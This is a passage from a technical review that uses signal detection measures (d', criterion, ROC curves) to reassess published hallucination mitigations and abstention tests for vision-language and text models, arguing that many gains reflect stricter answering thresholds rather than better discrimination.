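|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | LLaVA alone | 72.3% | 0.982 | 0.536 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| | Woodpecker | 87.2% | 0.792 | 0.048 | 2.5 | +0.4 |
| | RelCheck | 87.8% | 0.796 | 0.040 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
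| Popular | LLaVA alone | 67.8% | 0.982 | 0.626 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| | Woodpecker | 83.8% | 0.792 | 0.116 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| | RelCheck | 85.2% | 0.796 | 0.092 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Adversarial | LLaVA alone | 62.2% | 0.982 | 0.738 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| | Woodpecker | 80.4% | 0.792 | 0.184 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| | RelCheck | 81.4% | 0.796 | 0.168 | 1.8 | +0.1 |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 19 points, and d' rose on all three versions. The detector may have improved discrimination, but these gains don't establish that, because the threshold also moved a long way, and over that distance even mildly unequal spreads would affect d'. A z-ROC slope between 0.73 and 0.85 would put LLaVA and Woodpecker on the same curve in each version, and for RelCheck the range is 0.69 to 0.79. Such slopes are ordinary, and the OLM results imply one of 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random COCO questions.

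The original LLaVA might have achieved most of this improvement with a stricter threshold and no detector. Its weights are public, so anyone could check this by recording its Yes-No margins on the same 1,500 questions. Those margins would also give a better estimate of the original model's d', which is currently uncertain.

RelCheck's advantage over Woodpecker is too small to confirm with POPE. The difference in d' is about 0.1, and with 500 questions each estimate has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27.

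Questions about position provide better evidence that outside information helps. MME has 30 pairs of these questions. LLaVA alone answered both questions correctly in none of the pairs, Woodpecker in 11 and RelCheck in 18. Patil and colleagues tested whether RelCheck's stronger language model was responsible by giving it only Woodpecker's evidence. The position score barely changed, at 105 out of 200. Adding the box positions raised it to 122, and adding the recognised relations raised it to 135. Box positions were available for 52 of the 60 position questions and for hardly any of the others, so the improvement came on the questions that had new evidence. With only 60 questions, though, the size of the gain is uncertain.

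Even a clear gain would be an improvement in the combined system, not in LLaVA alone. Patil and colleagues attribute the higher precision to the detector, since the system answers "no" when the detector fails to find an object, whatever LLaVA said. Hits and false alarms depend heavily on the detector's confidence threshold for reporting an object, which Patil and colleagues set at 0.35. Varying this threshold would trace an ROC curve for the combined system. Testing the detector alone would show whether LLaVA adds anything to it on questions about whether an object is present.

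## Testing a mitigation that makes captions name fewer objects

A model writing a caption isn't asked whether particular objects are present. If it describes a kitchen without mentioning a refrigerator, it may have correctly judged that there isn't one, but the caption doesn't show this. An evaluator can count the objects the model invents but not the absent objects it correctly left out, so there is no obvious number of noise trials. The usual caption scores divide the number of hallucinations by something else instead, which can make a model that names fewer objects seem better at recognising them.

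We can still estimate a rough false-alarm rate from published scores. The estimates suggest that most of the mitigations below mainly moved the criterion, though a criterion change can't easily explain one result on an older model.

### CHAIR, recall and coverage

The standard measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced. It has two versions:

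CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

The original paper counted sentences for CHAIRs, while later studies count whole captions. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the photograph or mentioned it in a reference caption. Using only one of these sources made models appear to hallucinate more.

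Suppose a caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, but the picture has no bench. The caption's CHAIRi is 33%. The caption "There is a dog" has a CHAIRi of zero, although it leaves out the frisbee, so some papers also report object recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption names. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* uses recall to check that a lower CHAIR does not come from leaving out objects that are there.

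*AMBER* (2023), a benchmark of 1,004 images with its own annotations, calls the same quantity Cover (coverage). Its other caption metrics are a version of CHAIRi, the share of responses containing any hallucination (Hal), and how closely the hallucinations resemble those people might have (Cog). The benchmark's overall score combines CHAIR with F1 on yes/no questions and excludes coverage. Some papers don't report coverage at all, including *PruneHal* (2025), which proposes a mitigation and reports the three hallucination metrics.

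*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading hallucination scores can be without coverage. Its method, DARES, adds a correction to the model's internal activations as it generates text. With only one of the method's three components switched on, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses containing a hallucination fell from 33.2% to 6.5%, but coverage fell from 50.9% to 17.4%. This version averaged 3.8 across the three hallucination metrics (lower is better), compared with 9.3 for the complete method, which kept coverage at 50.3%.

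### Estimating the false-alarm rate

CHAIR recognises only the 80 MSCOCO categories that POPE also uses, plus their synonyms. Bendre and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't count invented objects outside the list. But the fixed list also provides the missing noise trials, because if a photograph contains P of the 80 categories, the caption could have wrongly named any of the other 80 − P.

Let R be recall and C be CHAIRi. The caption correctly names RP categories on average. Since hallucinated mentions make up a share C of all mentions, there are C/(1 − C) of them for every correct one. This gives

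hallucinated objects per image ≈ RPC / (1 − C)

FA ≈ RPC / ((1 − C)(80 − P))

The hit rate is simply R. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, report both numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 400 photographs, before and after a mitigation. They don't report P, so the table assumes three categories per photograph:

| | CHAIRi | Recall | Hallucinated objects per image | FA | d' | c |
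|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15.6% | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.56% | 3.31 | +0.88 |
| Mitigated | 9.6% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.29% | 3.28 | +1.12 |

The mitigation roughly halved the number of hallucinated objects, but d' hardly changed. On these figures, the model became less likely to name objects but no better at distinguishing those that were present from those that weren't. The choice of P doesn't affect this conclusion. With two or five categories per photograph, both values of d' change, but the gap between them stays at 0.03 or less.

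Repeated mentions are a bigger problem because CHAIRi counts every mention, while recall counts each object once. The formula therefore works only if captions repeat real and hallucinated objects equally often, but a long caption may well mention its main subject several times and a hallucinated object just once. If the unmodified model mentioned each real object 1.5 times for every mention of a hallucinated one, and the mitigated model mentioned each object only once, the unmodified model's d' would be 3.16 and the mitigation would have raised it by 0.12. Anyone with the captions can remove this uncertainty by counting each category once per caption.

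The values of d' are also not comparable with those from POPE. Most of the 77 absent categories are things like zebras and surfboards, which a model is very unlikely to mention when captioning a kitchen, so the noise trials are very easy. A miss may also mean that the model recognised an object but left it out of the caption, so c measures a bias against mentioning objects as well as a bias against judging them present.

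The conversion doesn't carry over directly to AMBER, which has no such 80-category list. AMBER also calculates each metric per image and then averages, whereas CHAIR pools the mentions from all images, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. If one caption names only one object, which isn't in the image, and another correctly names nine, averaging gives a hallucination rate of 50%, while pooling gives 10%.

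### Shorter captions from LLaVA

Sandhu and colleagues started with the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on at each step. They looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, disabled these candidates one at a time, and selected the 32 that most affected the probability of those words.

They then intervened on these heads in two ways. They trained a small add-on to prefer human-written captions to the model's own hallucinated ones, and made object words less likely whenever the 32 heads paid little attention to the image. CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0%. The average caption also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, which is unsurprising because the human captions used in training were short.

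To check whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained the same add-on on 32 random heads spread across the same layers. On a separate set of 200 images, CHAIRs was 40% with the random heads, no better than the baseline, and 10% with the selected ones. The selected heads clearly have a special influence on the captions, but it could be mostly over how much the model says. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this control doesn't establish better use of the image.

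They also limited every version of the model to the same number of tokens:

| Token limit | Unmodified: words | Unmodified: CHAIRs | Mitigated: words | Mitigated: CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 27.9 | 21.5% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 29.6 | 23.0% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.2% | 43.7 | 21.5% |

The mitigated model hallucinated less at every length limit, so cutting captions off doesn't fully explain the improvement. But captions under the same limit can still differ in length, and the mitigated model's were little more than half as long as the unmitigated model's.

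A fairer comparison is between the unmodified model at 64 tokens, where its captions averaged 49.5 words, and the mitigated model at 128 tokens, where they averaged 43.7. The gap in CHAIRs is then 6.5 points, less than half the 14-point gap in the main result. CHAIRi is 10.7% for the unmodified model and 9.2% for the mitigated one, a difference that could be due to chance. One result in the mitigation's favour is that its captions grew by 14 words between the 80-token and 128-token limits, while the share containing a hallucination did not rise. If the extra words named real objects, that would be evidence of better discrimination, but the comparison across limits doesn't include recall.

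### Six methods on three models

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* whether mitigations in general work by making models say less. They applied six methods to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID use contrastive decoding, which subtracts the output of a run with degraded input. AGLA and CAAC adjust attention, and CEI and AFTER edit the model's activations.

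Methods with less hallucination tended to have lower recall. The correlation between CHAIRs and recall was 0.73, and on AMBER the correlation between Hal and coverage was 0.70. Fazli and colleagues conclude that the methods often reduce hallucination by avoiding commitments, which they call "risk suppression".

The correlations are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may still be right. Both come from LLaVA-NeXT alone, and each uses only seven points (the unmodified model and the six methods). With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from just below zero to 0.96, and leaving out VCD lowers the correlation to 0.47. The published scores give higher CHAIR correlations for LLaVA-1.5 (0.90) and InstructBLIP (0.79), but on AMBER the correlation for InstructBLIP is only 0.20.

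Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle the question, because it compares the methods with one another and not with the unmodified model's ROC curve. The invented model C, for example, discriminates better than A and B. At a strict, a medium and a lax threshold, it could have false-alarm rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 and hit rates of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.98. Hallucination and recall rise together across these points, yet all of them lie above the curve of A and B.

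The false-alarm conversion is a more direct test. These values again assume three categories per photograph and ignore repeated mentions:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: d' | c | InstructBLIP: d' | c | LLaVA-NeXT: d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.38 | +0.86 | 3.23 | +0.92 | 3.18 | +1.21 |
| VCD | 3.36 | +0.84 | 3.18 | +0.92 | 3.24 | +1.10 |
| M3ID | 3.44 | +0.80 | 3.06 | +0.89 | 3.08 | +1.15 |
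| AGLA | 3.34 | +0.89 | 3.21 | +1.01 | 3.11 | +1.31 |
| CAAC | 3.31 | +1.00 | 3.28 | +1.03 | 3.20 | +1.22 |
| CEI | 3.25 | +1.14 | 3.33 | +1.16 | 3.15 | +1.20 |
| AFTER | 3.42 | +0.99 | 3.35 | +1.17 | 3.13 | +1.24 |

No method raised d' by more than 0.12. With 500 photographs, each value has a margin of error of about ±0.09 even if all the mentions are independent, so none of the increases is clear. On LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the three methods that cut hallucination most (CAAC, CEI and AFTER) all raised c by more than 0.1. This supports Fazli and colleagues' conclusion better than their correlations do. The values assume evidence curves of equal spread, which can't be checked from these scores.

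LLaVA-NeXT looks like an exception, though the evidence is weak. CAAC and CEI lowered CHAIRs there from 33.0% to 30.0% and 30.6%, while recall stayed within 0.2 points of its original 64.7%, as would be expected if discrimination had improved. But CEI raised CHAIRi from 9.1% to 9.8%, so the total number of hallucinated mentions seems to have gone up slightly even though fewer captions contained one. CAAC lowered CHAIRi to 8.7% and, by the conversion, removed about 5% of the hallucinated objects. Its three-point drop in CHAIRs amounts to 15 captions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

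AFTER improved both sides of the trade-off for LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER, raising coverage from 48.7% to 51.4% and lowering Hal from 31.3% to 30.3% and CHAIR from 7.4% to 6.4%. However, Fazli and colleagues used AMBER data to choose which attention heads AFTER edits and to train a small network that adjusts the edit. On the MSCOCO photographs, AFTER lowered recall from 79.6% to 76.5%.

### Contrastive decoding compared with greedy decoding and noise

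Bendre and colleagues tested captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer open models. The table shows CHAIRs and CHAIRi, in that order, on 500 photographs:

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint only | Sampling with VCD | Sampling with SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 / 13.9 | 57.4 / 17.3 | 53.4 / 16.3 | 57.2 / 17.4 | 51.8 / 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.8 / 7.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 29.6 / 9.9 |
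| InternVL3-8B | 29.4 / 8.1 | 33.5 / 9.1 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 9.3 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rates for every model. The plausibility constraint, which removes improbable words before sampling, did better on its own than both contrastive methods on the two newer models. LLaVA was the only model on which SID did better than the constraint alone.

As a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive correction on LLaVA with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. Replacing VCD's correction gave scores of 51.4 and 14.1, clearly better than VCD's own. Replacing SID's gave 51.5 and 15.0, which differed from SID's scores by no more than chance. The noise version also scored about two points better than the constraint alone. Random numbers are unlikely to help a model recognise objects, so differences of two points in this experiment probably mean little.

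These controls show that contrastive decoding has no advantage on CHAIR over simpler ways of choosing words. They don't show whether discrimination changed, because Bendre and colleagues report no recall. Fazli and colleagues' comparison of VCD with greedy decoding provides some of the missing recall figures. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD raised recall by 0.4 points and CHAIRi by 1.2, and on InstructBLIP it lowered recall and raised CHAIRi. LLaVA-NeXT was the only model on which the extra hallucinations came with a substantial rise in recall, from 64.7% to 69.9%.

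Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the corrections favour real objects over hallucinated ones. For every method and model, the corrections had raised the scores of hallucinated object words in the captions more often than they had lowered them. The researchers take this as evidence against contrastive decoding, but the argument is weak for two reasons. First, words whose scores were lowered were less likely to appear in the captions, so the words that did appear are a biased sample. Second, adding the same amount to every word's score changes nothing, so the direction of a correction matters less than whether it raises the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones.

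Their data on the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step avoid most of the selection problem. On average, VCD pushed real and hallucinated objects by nearly the same amount in all three models. SID favoured real objects in all three, by 0.70 log-odds in LLaVA, 0.34 in Qwen and 0.66 in InternVL, which agrees with its partial selectivity on yes/no questions. The correction may only be exaggerating preferences the model already had, without adding new evidence. Running SID with greedy decoding and measuring recall would be a fairer test than comparing SID under sampling with an unmodified model under greedy decoding.

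### Holding length, recall or intervention constant

Sandhu and colleagues consider a comparison at equal caption length, with people judging the quality, the most important missing control. Equal length would rule out the simplest explanation, but length is a poor measure of how many objects a caption names, because a model can fill a long caption with remarks about the lighting and mood. In Fazli and colleagues' results for LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER lengthened the average caption from 173 to 216 tokens while recall fell, and CEI shortened it to 140 tokens with almost no change in recall.

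It is better to hold recall constant, but the match has to be close. In *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the unmodified model's recall. Their method, RUDDER, summarizes the visual evidence when the model first processes the image and keeps adding that summary back as the model writes. With greedy decoding, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi from 13.6% to 10.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 9.5% to 7.0%.

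A 5% loss of recall could explain the LLaVA result. Suppose the unmodified model's recall was 0.80, close to what Fazli and colleagues measured. If RUDDER left recall at 0.80, d' rose from 3.42 to 3.52. If recall fell to the permitted minimum of 0.76, d' barely changed, at 3.41, and the method only made the model's threshold for naming objects stricter. The main comparison gives CHAIR without recall, so we can't tell which happened. Zou and colleagues do report that stronger steering lowers both CHAIR and recall, as a stricter threshold would.

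DARES comes closer to a matched comparison on AMBER. The complete method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 7.3% to 2.9%, while coverage fell from 50.9% to 50.3%. By the same calculation as before, the number of hallucinated objects fell by about 60%. If the spreads are equal and the starting false-alarm rate is between 0.1% and 1%, a threshold strict enough to remove that many would have cut coverage to roughly 40%. This is the strongest sign of better discrimination among these caption results, but it is an estimate from per-image averages, and Hu and colleagues apparently tuned the method's settings on the same benchmark.

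The result doesn't extend to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newest model they tested. DARES lowered its CHAIR from 5.0% to 3.8% and its coverage from 64.8% to 56.4%. A stricter threshold alone would have removed as many hallucinations and kept coverage at about 59%. InstructBLIP appears to gain the most, with CHAIR falling from 18.5% to 5.8% and coverage rising slightly, but the 18.5% baseline is suspicious because Fazli and colleagues measured 8.4% for the unmodified model on the same benchmark.

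Another control matches how often a method intervenes. The method in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) steers the model's activations only at steps where a risk score exceeds a threshold, and lowers that threshold when the model is uncertain about its next word. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method intervened at 58.0% of steps and had a CHAIRs of 29.0% and a CHAIRi of 13.6%. A version with a fixed threshold, set to intervene at 58.2% of steps, had a CHAIRs of 30.5% and a CHAIRi of 14.0%. So the timing of the interventions may matter a little. Alvi and colleagues call the margin modest and give no confidence intervals.

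Matching the intervention rate doesn't show what the interventions do, however. CHAIRs fell by almost half, from the unmodified model's 53.0% to 29.0%, while CHAIRi fell only from 15.3% to 13.6%. If hallucinations are scattered at random among captions, these figures imply that the number of correct object mentions also fell by about half. But the captions were only 9% shorter, so the remaining hallucinations may instead have been concentrated in fewer captions. Recall would show which explanation is right, but the caption results don't include it.

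Some researchers combine hallucination and recall into one score. Shi, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, use the harmonic mean of recall and one minus the average of CHAIRs and CHAIRi. Their method has an image generator draw the model's caption, which makes invented objects visible, and then steers the model away from that drawing and towards the original picture. They tried several strengths on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

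| Strength | CHAIRi | Recall | Combined score | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 0.810 | 0.730 | 3.44 | +0.84 |
| 0.10 | 12.7% | 0.801 | 0.746 | 3.45 | +0.88 |
| 0.11 | 11.8% | 0.775 | 0.751 | 3.40 | +0.95 |
| 0.12 | 12.7% | 0.760 | 0.746 | 3.33 | +0.96 |

The combined score is highest at a strength of 0.11, where d' is slightly lower than with no mitigation. Like F1, the score mixes discrimination with bias, so changing the threshold can raise it.

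### Building the unmodified model's curve

The yes/no test compared a mitigation with every threshold the original model could have used. An evaluator can do something similar for captions by deleting the objects about which the model was least confident:

1. Generate a caption for each photograph with the unmodified model, and record the probability of each object word when the model wrote it.
2. Label each object as real or hallucinated. *MetaToken* (2024), which trains classifiers to detect hallucinations, uses CHAIR to produce these labels.
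3. Delete every object whose probability is below a cut-off, counting each category once per caption, and compute recall and the number of hallucinated objects per photograph.
4. Repeat with other cut-offs and join the points.
5. Plot the mitigated model on the same graph. It has improved on this baseline only if its recall is higher than the curve's at the same number of hallucinated objects.

None of the caption studies above makes this comparison. Shi and colleagues test a mitigation at different strengths, but the resulting curves describe only the mitigated model, which can't serve as its own baseline.

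Filtering can only remove objects, so it suits mitigations that make captions name fewer objects. To extend the curve in the other direction, the evaluator would need to ask for more detail or collect several captions per photograph. The probability of a word also depends on phrasing, since a model that detects a sofa with high confidence may still split the probability between "sofa" and "couch". Adding up the probabilities of synonyms helps, but a poor confidence measure would make the filtering baseline too easy for the mitigation to beat.

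Radiologists already use graphs of this kind. A program that marks suspected tumours on a scan can put a false mark almost anywhere, so there is no fixed number of noise trials. A free-response ROC curve therefore plots the share of real lesions found against the average number of false marks per image. *T-SYNTH* (2025), a set of synthetic breast images, uses these curves to evaluate lesion detectors and explains that false marks per image reflect the extra work a system creates for clinicians. A caption model's recall and its hallucinated objects per photograph form one operating point on such a graph. *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) describes a single pair of rates from a cancer detector in the same way. The graph doesn't need the 80-category list, so it would also work for AMBER if evaluators pooled the counts.

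It also avoids a weakness of CHAIRi, which depends on how many objects the pictures contain. For example, the system in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) found 75.6% of lesions with 0.70 false marks per case, while an earlier system, tested on other patients, found 65.7% with 0.73. Yet the newer system's precision, equivalent to one minus CHAIRi, was lower, at 69% against 80%. The figures imply about two lesions per case in the newer test and more than four in the earlier one, which gave the earlier system more chances to make correct marks.

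The liver study evaluates marks on scans, not the sentences of a report, and it gives one operating point rather than a curve. It also screened 25,494 written reports for liver abnormalities, but had no verified labels to measure accuracy against. Applying free-response analysis to report text would require a list of the findings in each scan and a confidence value for each finding the model reports.

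## Defining hits and false alarms when a model may decline to answer

When a model answers a yes/no question about a picture, the picture determines whether "yes" is right. When a model may decline a factual question, whether the question is a signal trial or a noise trial can depend on the model. For example, "When was Adam Kalai born?" has a correct answer, but a model that lacks this information should decline to answer.

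A model's knowledge, discrimination and criterion for answering all affect how many false answers it gives. Knowledge is the share of questions it would get right if it had to answer them all, and discrimination here means how well it tells the questions it knows from those it doesn't. Most benchmarks publish only the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. These add up to 100%, so only two of them are independent, which is not enough to determine knowledge, discrimination and criterion separately.

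### A stricter threshold on 1,000 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions, and is always right when it answers one of these and always wrong when it answers any of the other 600. If it answers 320 of the 400 and 180 of the 600, H is 0.80 and FA is 0.30, which gives a d' of about 1.37 and a c of about −0.16.

Now raise c to 0.5 and leave d' unchanged. Turning the formulas round gives the new rates:

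z(H) = d'/2 − c = 0.18, so H = 0.57

z(FA) = −d'/2 − c = −1.18, so FA = 0.12

| | c = −0.16 | c = +0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 320 | 229 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 71 |
| Declined | 500 | 700 |
| Share of attempts that are right | 64% | 76% |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The model gives 109 fewer wrong answers, a 61% reduction, but also 91 fewer right ones. It is no better at distinguishing questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. The share of its attempts that are right also rises, so neither that increase nor the drop in errors is enough to show better discrimination.

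Extra knowledge would also reduce errors. If the model learned 200 more of the answers and kept its original H and FA, it would give 480 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Errors would fall by a third, with d' and c unchanged.

### Three ways to define the trials

Researchers have used three designs, which measure different abilities:

| Design | Signal trials | Noise trials | What discrimination means |
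|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable or unanswerable | Questions that have an answer | Questions that have none | Recognising whether an answer is available |
| Known or unknown | Questions the model gets right when made to answer | Questions it gets wrong when made to answer | Declining the questions it would get wrong |
| Confidence in own answers | The model's right answers | The model's wrong answers | Being more confident when right |

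When a test uses answerable and unanswerable questions, the evaluator decides in advance which questions belong to each class, and every model takes the same test. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three OpenAI models 50 questions, ten of which came with text that contained the answer. The models should have abstained on the other 40, because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the prompt pressed them to answer a question that had no answer.

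Hintsanen compared ordinary prompting with an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and with an external gate that blocked poorly supported answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Condition | Answerable questions answered | Other questions answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 10 of 10 | 19 of 40 | 1.75 | −0.81 |
| Instruction to abstain | 9 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 3.35 | +0.58 |
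| Gate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 2.35 | −0.52 |

The instruction seems to have improved discrimination a great deal, but the hit rate is based on only ten questions. The model answered nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. If it were 60%, a stricter threshold alone would have cut the 19 false alarms to about three, which is not far from the zero observed. A test of this kind needs many more answerable questions.

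This design also misses an important kind of hallucination, in which a model invents an answer to a question that has a real one. A question about Kalai's birthday counts as a signal trial, so a model that makes up a date scores a hit for answering. A model could therefore be excellent at noticing missing documents and still invent facts such as birthdays.

The known/unknown design deals with this problem by testing the model twice. An and Xu (2025) use it in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* to evaluate models trained to abstain. They call a question known if the original model answers it correctly and unknown if it answers incorrectly. They then count how often the trained model answers or declines questions of each kind. The share of known questions it answers is H, and the share of unknown questions it answers is FA.

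Some results of the second test are hard to classify as hits or false alarms. The trained model may answer a known question wrongly. An evaluator can count this as a hit, since the model was right to try, but should report it separately as lost knowledge. The model may also answer an unknown question correctly, through a lucky guess or because training changed what it knows. An and Xu's table of outcomes has no cell for this case.

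In the confidence design, the model answers every question, and the evaluator checks whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This gives an ROC curve, which shows how well a system could do by withholding answers below a confidence cut-off. But the evaluator can't measure the model's own operating point, because the model hasn't declined any questions. Its answer probabilities may be highly informative even if it never says "I don't know".

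### Tests in which every question calls for abstention

Hintsanen also ran a larger test with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The prompt's field for supporting text was always empty. Hintsanen treated abstention as the only correct response, so every question was a noise trial.

When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 questions, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. With the gate, each model declined 98 to 100. Hintsanen concludes that the gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention whatever the model's ability, but this result concerns only false alarms.

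The test has no questions with good supporting text, so GPT-3.5-turbo's false-alarm rate of 0.38 is compatible with almost any level of discrimination. Its d' would be zero if it also answered 38% of such questions, and 1.95 if it answered 95% of them.

The way the gate works makes the missing hit rate especially important. It adds up three scores between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the total is below 1.35:

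- agreement among three sampled answers
- word overlap between the answers to the original question and a rephrased version
- the share of the answer's words that appear in the supporting text

With no supporting text, the last score is always zero. The gate then blocks the answer unless the overlap score is at least 0.35 when all three samples agree, or at least 0.68 when only two agree. This makes the gate much stricter on questions without supporting text, including those the model could answer correctly from memory.

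The ordinary prompt's score of 100% hallucination is also hard to interpret. Hintsanen counted a reply as an abstention only if it began with "abstain", a word the ordinary prompt didn't ask for. That rule counted both "I don't know" and correct answers from memory as hallucinations. Hintsanen says the test measures how reliably each method enforces abstention and does not measure factual accuracy.

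### Signal and noise trials that differ between models

Another difficulty with the known/unknown and confidence designs is that the trial classes depend on the model. In An and Xu's experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially got 68.4% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions right and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 51.7%, so at least one question in six was a signal trial for Llama and a noise trial for Qwen. A difference between their d' values could therefore reflect the different trial classes rather than a difference in discrimination.

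Two models with identical confidence can have different AUCs if they answer different questions correctly. In an invented example, two models take a test with 500 easy questions, 400 medium ones and 100 hard ones. Both have the same confidence on every question, with a mean of 2 for easy questions, 1 for medium and 0 for hard, and a standard deviation of 1 at each level. The weaker model gets only the easy questions right, while the stronger one also gets the medium ones right. The AUC is 0.79 for the weaker model and 0.85 for the stronger, because the medium questions are signal trials for the stronger model but hard-to-reject noise trials for the weaker one.

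A different mix of questions could reverse the advantage. If a stronger model's few remaining errors are near misses, they will be harder to detect than a weaker model's wild guesses.

Whether a model counts as knowing an answer also depends on the question format. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 TriviaQA questions with four options each, and it picked the right one 97.5% of the time. Without options, it answered only about 58% of a larger TriviaQA sample correctly, even after improved scoring. The wrong options may have been too easy to rule out, but a model can recognise many answers it fails to produce. The evaluator should therefore determine which questions a model knows using the same format as the test that allows abstention.

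Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people's confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of models' ability to monitor their own performance, describes the standard solution, meta-d', which is the d' an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d' gives a ratio that is 1 when the ratings use all the evidence behind the decision. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d' for AI systems whenever possible, but acknowledges recent challenges to the idea that the ratio doesn't depend on how well someone performs the task.

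The ratio of meta-d' to d' doesn't work for open factual questions because it requires a first decision between two alternatives, such as "yes" and "no", followed by a confidence rating. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that a model writing a free answer makes no such decision. An evaluator who calculates the ratio anyway has to get both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1.

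A simpler way to compare two models is to give them the same trial classes. The evaluator makes both answer every question, then keeps only the questions that both get right and those that both get wrong. This discards the questions on which their knowledge differs, so the result applies only to the questions that remain. When comparing one model before and after a mitigation, the evaluator can use the original model's answers to define the classes for both versions, as in An and Xu's design.

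### Answer probability as evidence

Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the source of many of the text-model results on this subject, uses the confidence design. It tested the open models Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, the last of which was not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study used each answer's average log-probability as the evidence.

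AUC rose with temperature for every model on both sets of questions. On TriviaQA the values were:

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 |

Accuracy fell over the same temperature range, by 25.6 points for the base model, so the higher temperature moved at least 1,280 of the 5,000 questions from the signal class to the noise class. When a model knows an answer but samples an improbable word, it gives a wrong answer with a low probability. Such errors are easy to tell apart from correct answers, so adding them to the noise class raises AUC without making the model better at recognising what it doesn't know.

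Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to the wider spread of log-probabilities at higher temperatures. Spreading alone can't change their order, so it can't change the true AUC, but it can affect an AUC calculated from bins. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and answers in the same bin count as ties. If most answers fall into a few bins at low temperatures, the calculation ignores real differences between them and AUC comes out too low.

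The follow-up study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, casts doubt on Cacioli's report that AUC was robust to the choice of bins. It analysed the same three models' answers using eight bins with equal numbers of answers. With much the same scoring rule, Mistral's AUC at a temperature of 1.0 was 0.855 instead of 0.713.

The follow-up also found a much weaker effect of temperature. It measured the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes:

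I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, not the hit rate. The value is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it shows exactly which answers are right. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the value varied by only 0.009 for Mistral and 0.016 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but by 0.103 for the base model. The claim that temperature improves discrimination is therefore well supported only for the base model, at least over that range.

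### Slopes that depend on the bins

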